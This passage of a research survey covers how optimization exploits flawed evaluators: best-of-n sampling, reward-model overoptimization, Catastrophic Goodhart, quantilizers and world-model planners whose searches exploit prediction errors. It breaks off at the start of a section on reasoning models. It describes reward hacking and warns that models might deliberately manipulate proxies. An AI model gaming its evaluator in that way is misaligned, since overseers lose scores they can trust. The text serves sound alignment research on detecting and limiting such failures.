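Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. For 1,000 prompts, the most probable response was empty 70.7% of the time for LLaMA, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. They also found failures that the translation model did not have. LLaMA's top response often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's was sometimes a placeholder meaning "no output". When LLaMA's top response was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one answer.

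These are small models by current standards, and the difference between LLaMA and its two offshoots shows how much the figures depend on training. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but still looks for ways to use the mode once the causes of bad modes are known. Yoshida and colleagues had some success with this by adding a classifier that steered LLaMA's beam search away from low-quality responses. Human raters preferred the result 55% of the time and plain beam search 30.5% of the time.

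### Choosing by a measure of quality

A translation model's probability for a sentence estimates how likely a person would be to write exactly those words. It does not measure an agent's goals. An empty output can be more probable than any one good translation without being better, so the empty translations do not show that an agent would ruin its plans by searching hard for what it values. A closer test needs an evaluator built to judge quality.

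Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used translation metrics to choose among 128 translations of each sentence by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Most of the metrics were neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Developers also select chatbot answers this way, using reward models. Choosing the best of 128 is only 7 bits of selection in the proponent's terms. One metric, MetricX, scores translations by their errors, so lower is better. Its average score was 1.58 for greedy search and 0.66 for the translations selected with it. Human raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs and found no improvement over greedy search.

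A second neural metric, XCOMET-XXL, did not expose the problem. It also scored the translations chosen using MetricX higher than those from greedy search, 85.5 against 82.3. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that such metrics share a weakness for fluent but inaccurate translations. Scores based on simple word overlap fell, in one case from 26.4 to 18.1, but these are often low for good translations that use different words from the reference.

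The raters did find a significant improvement when the program ranked all 128 translations by several metrics and took the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination included word-overlap measures as well as neural metrics. A translation that one metric overrates gains little if the others rank it low. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric to greedy ones, so how far a program can select by one metric before the translations stop improving probably depends on the metric and on the model that supplies the candidates.

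## Keeping the best of many samples

Picking one of 128 translations by a quality metric is *best-of-n* sampling. A generator produces $n$ candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The sceptic in the forum dispute bet on this method, predicting that of 10,000 pictures from a face generator, the five that a fragile classifier scores highest will still show faces. Such a generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture, so it is unlikely to produce the images that look nothing like a face but would score higher than any real one.

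### How far 10,000 draws reach

By the proponent's count, in which each bit halves the field, keeping one picture in 10,000 takes 13.3 bits of selection, and keeping five takes 11. Suppose one picture in a million fools the classifier into giving a very high score. Reaching it takes about 20 bits. The chance that 10,000 draws include at least one such picture is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

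With a million draws the chance is 63%, and with 10 million it is 99.995%.

Best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the generator, because the evaluator can only choose an output that appears among the $n$ draws. This limit holds for any evaluator, however bad, but it applies to each decision separately. An agent that draws 10,000 plans for every decision has a 63% chance of drawing the one-in-a-million error at least once within 100 decisions.

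### Searching for better pictures

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran searches much like the one in the bet. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so different starting noise gives different pictures. For each of 200 text prompts, they generated pictures with the model FLUX.1-dev and kept the one that scored highest. Their computing budget works out to 96 pictures per prompt, or 6.6 bits.

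They tried three scorers. One predicts how people would rate a picture's looks, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts which pictures people prefer overall. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then graded the results out of 100.

| Picture kept | Looks | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First one drawn | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
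| Highest for looks | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| Highest CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| Highest ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Best average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Choosing pictures by either their looks or their match to the prompt made them worse on the other measure, which Ma and colleagues call "verifier hacking". The losses were only about 2%, though, and Gemini's grade rose in every case. The chosen pictures still resembled the generator's ordinary output, as the sceptic would expect. By contrast, when earlier researchers trained a generator to raise the same kinds of score, its pictures could all end up as a single high-scoring type.

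A scorer that rates pictures one at a time can also miss a fault in the set as a whole. In separate tests, Ma and colleagues used a generator that makes pictures of a named type of object, and kept the ones that an image classifier recognized most confidently. The selected pictures were easier to recognize but less varied.

These results favour the sceptic, but 96 pictures is far fewer than 10,000, and the scorers were not chosen for being fragile. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that samples from such searches could serve as adversarial examples against the scorers, and suggests using those samples to train better scorers.

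The number of pictures limits the selection only if the search draws them all independently. A search could instead make two pictures, keep the better one, make two variations on it, and repeat this for 48 rounds. It would also produce 96 pictures, but it could apply up to 48 bits of selection, though in practice it may apply far fewer. When Ma and colleagues tried this kind of search, it raised the scores slightly less than independent draws did, because each round stayed close to the previous picture.

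### Reward models

Chatbot developers use best-of-n with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response they will prefer. They also use reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimizing harder for a high score with either method.

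In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized responses for the proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

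To measure the amount of optimization, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new distribution of responses $P$ and the generator's original distribution $P_0$:

$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

This is the average, over the new responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. For best-of-n it depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the kept response's rank among everything the generator might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Its density is $n u^{n-1}$, where a single draw has density 1, and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$. So

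$$D = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n = 10{,}000$ this comes to 8.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 11.8 bits. This is lower than 13.3 bits because the divergence averages over every response the program might keep, and only those at the very top of the ranking become 10,000 times as likely.

With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

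$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. On both curves, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gain disappears at four times the divergence at which the gold score peaks. If the peak came at 100 samples, for example, the gain would be gone at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

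They think the decline comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

In the forum dispute, the proponent expected a more capable generator to find more of the evaluator's flaws. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This is weak evidence against the proponent's view, since it covers only two sizes of GPT-3-era model. Gao and colleagues also warn that the trends may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

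Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models: a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and as many as 8,192 responses per prompt. They wanted to know how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ allow a gain that grows roughly as

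$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

The amount of data sets a limit because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest. As Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best achievable gold score closely followed the predicted curve. Since $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$ for best-of-n, the formula implies that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Drawing more samples than that doesn't help and may do harm.

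### Why training can reach further than sampling

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain. They concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Divergence is also a poor guide to safety. Suppose a generator produces a certain exploit once in a million responses. A trained policy could produce it 1% of the time, behave exactly like the generator otherwise, and have a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Best-of-n would need 10,000 samples to make the exploit that common, and its divergence would be a hundred times larger. So a small divergence, unlike a small $n$, does not guarantee that rare exploits stay rare.

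Selection also builds up if developers repeatedly select the generator's best outputs and train it to imitate them, whereas the sceptic's bet assumes that the generator doesn't change. Suppose they keep the best of 100 samples each round, and the exploit always wins when it appears. Its frequency rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 after the first round, 1% after the second and 63% after the third, although no round applies more than 6.6 bits of selection.

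An agent can over-optimize even if it has no separate evaluator to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

### How large and how common the errors are

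Developers who train a chatbot with a reward model usually add a penalty for diverging from the original chatbot, hoping to keep the outputs within the range where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not very rare. Some policies then score arbitrarily high on average and diverge arbitrarily little from the original chatbot, yet are almost no better than it. Such a policy only has to produce slightly more of the few outputs that the reward model enormously overrates.

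For selection alone, their result resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. If the errors are independent of true worth and have a much heavier tail, the average worth of accepted responses eventually returns to the generator's average as the acceptance threshold rises. If the errors have a very light tail, as in a bell curve, and true worth has no upper limit, the average worth of accepted responses keeps rising.

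Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. Kwa's team also ran an attack program that altered a text step by step to raise Starling's score. The chat model would write the program's highest-scoring text about once in $10^{582}$ responses, so best-of-n would need more than 1,900 bits of selection to reach it.

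The sceptic's method protects well against inputs as strange as that one, but much less well against ordinary biases, such as overrating long answers, because any large batch of responses will include some long ones. In the previous section's translation test, 7 bits of selection were enough to raise a metric's score without any improvement that human raters could detect.

If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on a response's true worth. Suppose an evaluator scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but makes large errors on those within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then come from this middle group, so even the strictest selection never gets much beyond one standard deviation above average. (The paper gives this limit as zero, but it should be one.) If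 the evaluator made its largest errors on bad responses instead, strict selection would return bad responses.

Best-of-n can do harm even when the evaluator's average error is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this harm can grow with the square root of $n$. Suppose an evaluator's errors have a root-mean-square size of $\varepsilon$ across the generator's responses, but all of the error falls on about one response in $n$. Each of those responses can then be wrong by about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, and $n$ draws will probably include one. In the paper's construction, best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least $0.17\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.17, or 17 times the root-mean-square error. This is a worst case, because the construction matches the rarity of the errors to the number of draws.

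### Selecting less sharply

One remedy is to stop at the right $n$. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state that true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so a program can look for a single peak. They state this theorem for any measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose responses ranked by score between the top 10% and the top 0.1% are good, those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001% are bad, and those above that are good again. The best of 100 will usually be good, the best of 10,000 bad and the best of a million good. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases.

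Another remedy is *soft best-of-n*, which draws $n$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is that response's score. This is the proponent's temperature rule applied to a limited batch, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/T$.

The Liemond example showed that softening fails when a flawed plan's score is far above the rest. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this in their tuning method by replacing scores with ranks between 0 and 1. With 10,000 responses and $\lambda = 10$, the top response has only a 0.1% chance of being picked, whatever its original score. On average, the pick still ranks higher than 90% of the generator's responses.

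In one test, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that agreed with the true score except among its top 5% of responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Their method for choosing $\lambda$ needs a set of responses whose true quality is known, for instance from a stronger but more expensive judge. This is reasonable to require for chatbot answers, but hard to obtain for plans that no available judge can assess.

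Researchers proposed further remedies in 2026:

- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that reward models fail on unfamiliar responses, and adds a pessimistic correction to best-of-n. In its tests, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as $n$ increased, while the corrected version kept improving.
- *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges methods by how often their responses win a comparison. Best-of-n can still over-optimize by this standard. The paper offers a variant that provably does not, but acknowledges that it may be too conservative in practice.
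- *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that robot controllers increasingly pick actions with over-optimistic scores as $n$ grows. Softer selection among 75 candidates helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that limits its own selection. It starts with a distribution over plans that its designers trust, such as the plans a competent person might come up with. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, in which plans tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to the trusted distribution.

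If the trusted distribution gives plan $p$ a probability of $P(p)$, the quantilizer picks it with probability $Q(p) \le P(p)/q$. For any cost $c(p)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,c(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_p P(p)\,c(p).$$

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of picking a plan at random from the trusted distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including harm that the evaluator ignores or mistakes for a benefit. If one trusted plan in a million is a disaster and $q$ is 1%, the quantilizer picks a disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions on average.

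Keeping the best of 100 samples has the same ceiling, since it also makes any plan at most 100 times as likely. But the quantilizer's picks rank at the 99.5th percentile on average, the highest average possible under that ceiling, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. An agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 plans and picking one of the top 100 at random. Picking at random from the five pictures in the sceptic's bet would roughly match a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.05%. A one-in-a-million picture would then come up at most about 0.2% of the time.

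*Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. The paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A generator that imitates people could supply one that might be good enough for ordinary tasks. For tasks beyond human ability, good plans may be rarer than disasters. Suppose only one human-like plan in a billion would work, while one in a million is a disaster that scores just as well. To have a good chance of picking a working plan, the agent would need a $q$ of around one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow it to pick a disaster every time.

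Designers also have to decide how much risk to accept, and *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build the same limit into new agents it creates, or to keep it when it modifies itself.

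## Robots and game agents that plan inside a learned world model

Best-of-n draws candidates independently, scores them once and stops. Robot planners often search for many rounds, using the best candidates from each round to decide what to try next. They also rely on a world model learned from recordings, so their search can exploit errors in the model's predictions as well as in the evaluator.

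### Two ways to search

Most of these planners work with camera images. An *encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Designers set a task by supplying an image of the goal. A plan's *cost* is the distance between its predicted final state and the latent state of the goal image, so the best-scoring plan is the one with the lowest cost.

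The usual planner is the *cross-entropy method*. With the settings that Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, it works as follows:

1. The planner starts with a normal distribution over action sequences.
2. It draws 300 sequences from the distribution.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead, and the planner calculates the cost.
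4. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and fits a new normal distribution to them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 30 rounds. The mean of the last distribution is the plan.
6. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, takes a new image, and the planner starts again.

Each plan takes 9,000 predictions. Other systems use fewer. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) draws 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 300 candidates and 15 rounds for one task, and 120 candidates and one round for another. All of these planners test only a tiny fraction of the possible plans.

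The rounds make the search more selective than its size suggests. Keeping the best of 9,000 independent draws applies 13 bits of selection, whereas keeping the top tenth in each of 30 rounds could apply about 100 bits (3.3 per round), though the later rounds mostly settle small details.

A planner can also use *gradient descent*. Because the world model is a neural network, a program can calculate how the cost would change if each action were slightly different. The planner starts from a random sequence $a$ and repeatedly adjusts all its actions in the direction that lowers the cost:

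$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a \lVert \hat z(a) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z(a)$ is the predicted final state and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Agrawal and colleagues used 100 steps, each of which needs one prediction instead of 300. On a task called PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, gradient descent took between seconds and a couple of minutes per plan, and the cross-entropy method between a few minutes and over half an hour.

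### How a search exploits the model

Suppose a robot has to travel 10 metres straight ahead. It moves 2 metres for each unit of action, but its world model predicts 1 metre. The search starts with small actions and increases them while the predicted distance to the goal falls.

| Total action in the plan | Predicted distance from the goal | True distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 8 m | 6 m |
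| 5 units | 5 m | 0 m |
| 8 units | 2 m | 6 m |
| 10 units | 0 m | 10 m |

Partway through the search, the planner finds a plan that would take the robot exactly to the goal. It then replaces that plan with one that overshoots by 10 metres, because the model's error makes the second plan look better.

A published world model had a fault of this kind. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a task called Wall, where an agent must go through a door into another room. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the actual change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data looked normal.

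Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on 148 Wall problems and tested the current plan after every round. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%, and the final plan failed on 5% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. No opponent was involved and ordinary testing had not revealed the flaw, which is what the proponent in the forum dispute warned about.

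Longer search can go wrong even without such a systematic fault. The candidates become more alike from round to round, so the choice between them depends more on the model's errors. Tian and colleagues tried out 50 candidates from a single round on Wall. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% at round 20. If the errors are independent of the true costs, this share equals the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ in Smith and Winkler's correction, and the errors would have grown from about 0.4 times the size of the real differences to slightly larger than them.

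The damage varies greatly between tasks. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including a second planner that also works by sampling. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. This helps explain why Agrawal and colleagues viewed the cross-entropy method more favourably. They found that gradient descent lowered only the predicted cost, while the cross-entropy method also brought the agent closer to the goal. But they measured this on PointMaze, a maze task where Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method's final plan still solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved.

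The model's predictions are a poor guide to which plans will fail. Comparing the predicted costs of one failing plan and one successful plan for Wall would identify the failing one about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Checking whether the predicted outcome looks unusual doesn't help much either, because the search selects plans whose predicted outcome looks like the goal.

### Looking ahead in Atari games

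An agent can also lose performance by searching when its predictions are perfect. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, took Atari agents of a type called Rainbow, which use a value network to estimate the future score from each action and normally play without search. They added an exhaustive search of the next one to four steps. The search ran on an emulator that reproduces the game exactly, so any mistake had to come from the value network. It chose the first action of the sequence with the highest value of

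$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^d\, Q(s_d, a_d),$$

where $d$ is the search depth, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $Q$ the network's estimate at the end of the sequence, and $\gamma$ a number below one that discounts later rewards. In a game with 18 actions, a depth of four means 104,976 sequences.

In many games the search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was largest at a search depth of one. In one position from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the agent without search correctly moved left, but the agent with one-step search moved right. The agent had rarely moved right in such positions during training, so its network had little data on what follows and overestimated the value of that move. The agent with one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of Breakout positions, and in 2% of positions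 in Frostbite, which has 18 actions.

Hallak and colleagues' correction lowers the value of every sequence that starts with an action the original agent would not have chosen. Let $\sigma_o$ be the typical error after the agent's usual action, $\sigma_e$ the larger error after other actions, and $A$ the number of actions. Before discounting, the penalty is roughly

$$\sqrt{2 \ln A}\,\left(\sigma_e \sqrt{d} - \sigma_o \sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\sigma_e - \sigma_o}{2}.$$

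This penalty estimates how much more the search will overrate the best unfamiliar sequence than the best familiar one. If $\sigma_o$ is 1, $\sigma_e$ is 2 and the depth is two, the penalty is 2.5 with four actions and 3.9 with 18. The program estimates both errors from how much the network's values change after a one-step lookahead. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, and Hallak and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a tuned constant.

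With the correction, scores rose steadily as the search went deeper. At a depth of four, they were often more than double the original agent's, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. In Asteroids, search without the correction worked just as well.

Agents that searched during training did not need the correction. After two days of training, one such agent scored 2,093 in Asteroids with a search depth of one and 17,929 with a depth of four. As in self-play, the network had learned from the situations the search led to.

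### Planners compared with direct policies

A robot can also act on a policy without planning. *V-JEPA 2* compared a planner with Octo, a policy that imitates human demonstrations. On real robot arms in two laboratories, the planner picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. The planner took 16 seconds per action. A planner based on Cosmos, a larger model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action and never completed either task.

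The experimenters helped the planner with these tasks by supplying images of two subgoals. Without subgoals, planners often fail. In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) tested four pick-and-place tasks on a real robot, with 80 trials per method. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used 16 simulated tasks.

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Alrasheed and colleagues |
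|---|---|---|
| Planner given only the final goal | 0% | 30% |
| Direct policy | 13.8% | 65% |
| Planner with subgoals | 55.0% | 76% |
| Planner with subgoals and proposals from the policy | 68.8% | 77% |

Liu and colleagues used a video generator to produce the subgoals, while Alrasheed and colleagues took them from an expert's solution to the same problem.

The planner's difficulty with distant goals comes mainly from its evaluator. To move a cup, a robot first has to reach for it, which can make the scene look less like the goal, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead gives the reach a poor score. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, so that every prediction was correct. With a five-step look-ahead, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Success at twenty steps was almost the same with the learned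 model, at 40%. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not let the planner handle more distant targets.

Planning helps most when the policy is weak. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated two-stage tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on five demonstrations per task. It succeeded 38% of the time alone and 60% with their planner. The policy in *Cosmos Policy* (2026) was trained on up to 50 demonstrations per task and succeeded 97.6% of the time without planning. On two harder tasks with real robots, planning raised its average score by 12.5 points. The planner chose among several proposals from the policy and took about 5 seconds to select 2 seconds of movement.

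Learning to predict may be useful even if the robot never uses the predictions to choose an action. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict video as well as actions, then turned off the video prediction when the robot acted. The policy took only 0.19 seconds to respond and succeeded on 91.8% of simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for versions that generated a future before acting. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8%. *iWAM* (2026) found that skipping video prediction when acting works as well as generating a future on familiar tasks but falls well behind on unfamiliar ones. The versions that look ahead generate one future rather than comparing many, so these results measure the value of looking ahead but not of searching over plans.

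Planning with a large world model can be too slow to use in real time. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports that comparing 128 plans in real time with such a model took at least 16 high-end H200 processors. The researchers instead trained a policy inside the model, which moves the computation into training. An optimizer can still exploit the model's errors during that training.

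### What the remedies cost and what they change

**Frequent replanning** corrects errors after they happen but doesn't make the world model more accurate. In the ten-metre example, a robot that carries out the whole plan overshoots by 10 metres, and its next plan takes it back to the start. If it carries out only the first fifth of each plan, it cuts the remaining distance by 40% each time and is 6 centimetres from the goal after ten plans.

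In Tian and colleagues' tests, replanning raised success from 64% to 70% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. On Wall it reached 88%, but there each search also stopped after 10 rounds, before most of the damage occurred. Replanning takes time at every step. At 16 seconds per action, the 18 steps allowed for a pick-and-place task in *V-JEPA 2* take nearly five minutes. Replanning also cannot undo a serious mistake, such as dropping a glass.

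**Staying close to the training data** lets a planner search where its model is more likely to be accurate. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in training. But limiting single actions still allows unusual combinations of ordinary ones. When Tian and colleagues kept all actions within the range of the training data, success rose from 39% to 52% on Wall but fell from 64% to 61% on Cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been outside that range before the limit.

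Planners can also start from a policy's proposals, much as the sceptic suggested. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) found that a learned action generator reduced the world model's false predictions during planning. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans near the policy's own action and reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

A planner that stays close to a policy's proposals may miss good plans the policy would not propose. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner chose among only eight proposals (3 bits of selection), and success stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or movements because none of the proposals was good. Liu and colleagues let the search move away from the policy's proposal, and even a policy that solved only 3.3% of medium-length PushT tasks alone improved the planner. But a search that can move further away has more opportunity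 to exploit the model.

**Ensembles** use several world models and add a penalty when they disagree. If $\bar c(a)$ is a plan's average predicted cost and $s(a)$ the standard deviation of the predictions, the planner minimizes

$$\bar c(a) + \beta\, s(a),$$

where $\beta$ sets how pessimistic it is. Suppose five models predict that plan A will end about 2 metres from the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For plan B they predict 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 metres, which gives an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.26. With $\beta = 1$, plan A costs 2.06 and plan B 2.26, so the planner chooses A. But if all five models wrongly predict 0 metres for plan B, there is no penalty and the planner chooses B.

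On Wall, an ensemble of five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% when the labels were correct. The ensemble probably fell short because all five predictors had learned from the same wrong positions. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction. *Cosmos Policy* uses a variant that needs less computation. It makes 15 value predictions for each proposal with one network and averages those in the majority. This reduces random errors but not those the network makes every time.

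Tian and colleagues' remedy was to train a small network on real recordings to infer which actions lead from one state to the next. They then penalized plans whose actions did not match those the network inferred from the predicted states. In the ten-metre example, the model predicts that 10 units of action will move the robot 10 metres, but in real recordings that distance takes only 5 units, so the plan is penalized. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and raised success on Wall to 76%. It is less useful where the search already worked. On PushT with one of the models, success fell from 67% to 52%.

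**Retraining the world model** is the most direct way to remove its errors. Agrawal and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, they carried out the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on what happened. In the second, called adversarial training, they made small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to maximize the model's error, and trained the model to predict the correct outcome. The table gives success rates on about 50 problems per task, all with replanning.

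| Task | Cross-entropy method, original model | Gradient descent, original model | Gradient descent, trained on the planner's own plans | Gradient descent, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 92% | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 82% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 66% | 42% | Not tested | 76% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped on only one of three tasks, although it addresses the errors the planner had found. Agrawal and colleagues think the main problem was that small changes to an action changed the predicted cost erratically, and that the extra data did not fix this. Adversarial training made the predictions change more smoothly. It needs no simulator but takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

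Training on failures can help when the original data contain only successes. The model in *Cosmos Policy* at first did not predict that the robot would lose its grip on a bag. After training on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, it predicted this better and the planner avoided the mistake, but collecting those attempts required running real robots.

Replanning and staying close to the data mostly limit what the search can do, or how long an error lasts. Ensembles and Tian and colleagues' check change the score, and retraining changes the model used to compute it. Searching harder directly tests whether such a change makes the score robust. With Tian and colleagues' check in place, doubling the number of search rounds raised success slightly on Cube, from 79% to 82%, but lowered it on Wall, from 76% to 65%. The longer search was still finding plans that scored well under both the world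 model and the check but failed when the agent carried them out.

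## Language models that reason without a search program

The robot planners in the previous section each had a separate program that proposed plans, scored them and discarded most of them. A language model has no such program and answers a question by writing one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time. The proponent in the 2023 thread concluded that language models have no planner that could exploit their evaluator, and that they need robustness only against hostile users. The proponent also doubted that policy gradient alone would produce a generally capable agent, because a reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which actions contributed to the result.

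Reasoning models provide a test of both opinions. Developers train these language models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

### Learning from groups of answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first openly available reasoning models. Stronger models now exist, but the paper gives an unusually full account of the training. An experimental version called R1-Zero is closest to the agent that the sceptic described. It began as an ordinary language model trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples to imitate. A program rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, code that passed tests, and responses in the required format.

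The training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each answer's *advantage* measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

An optimizer then adjusts the network to increase

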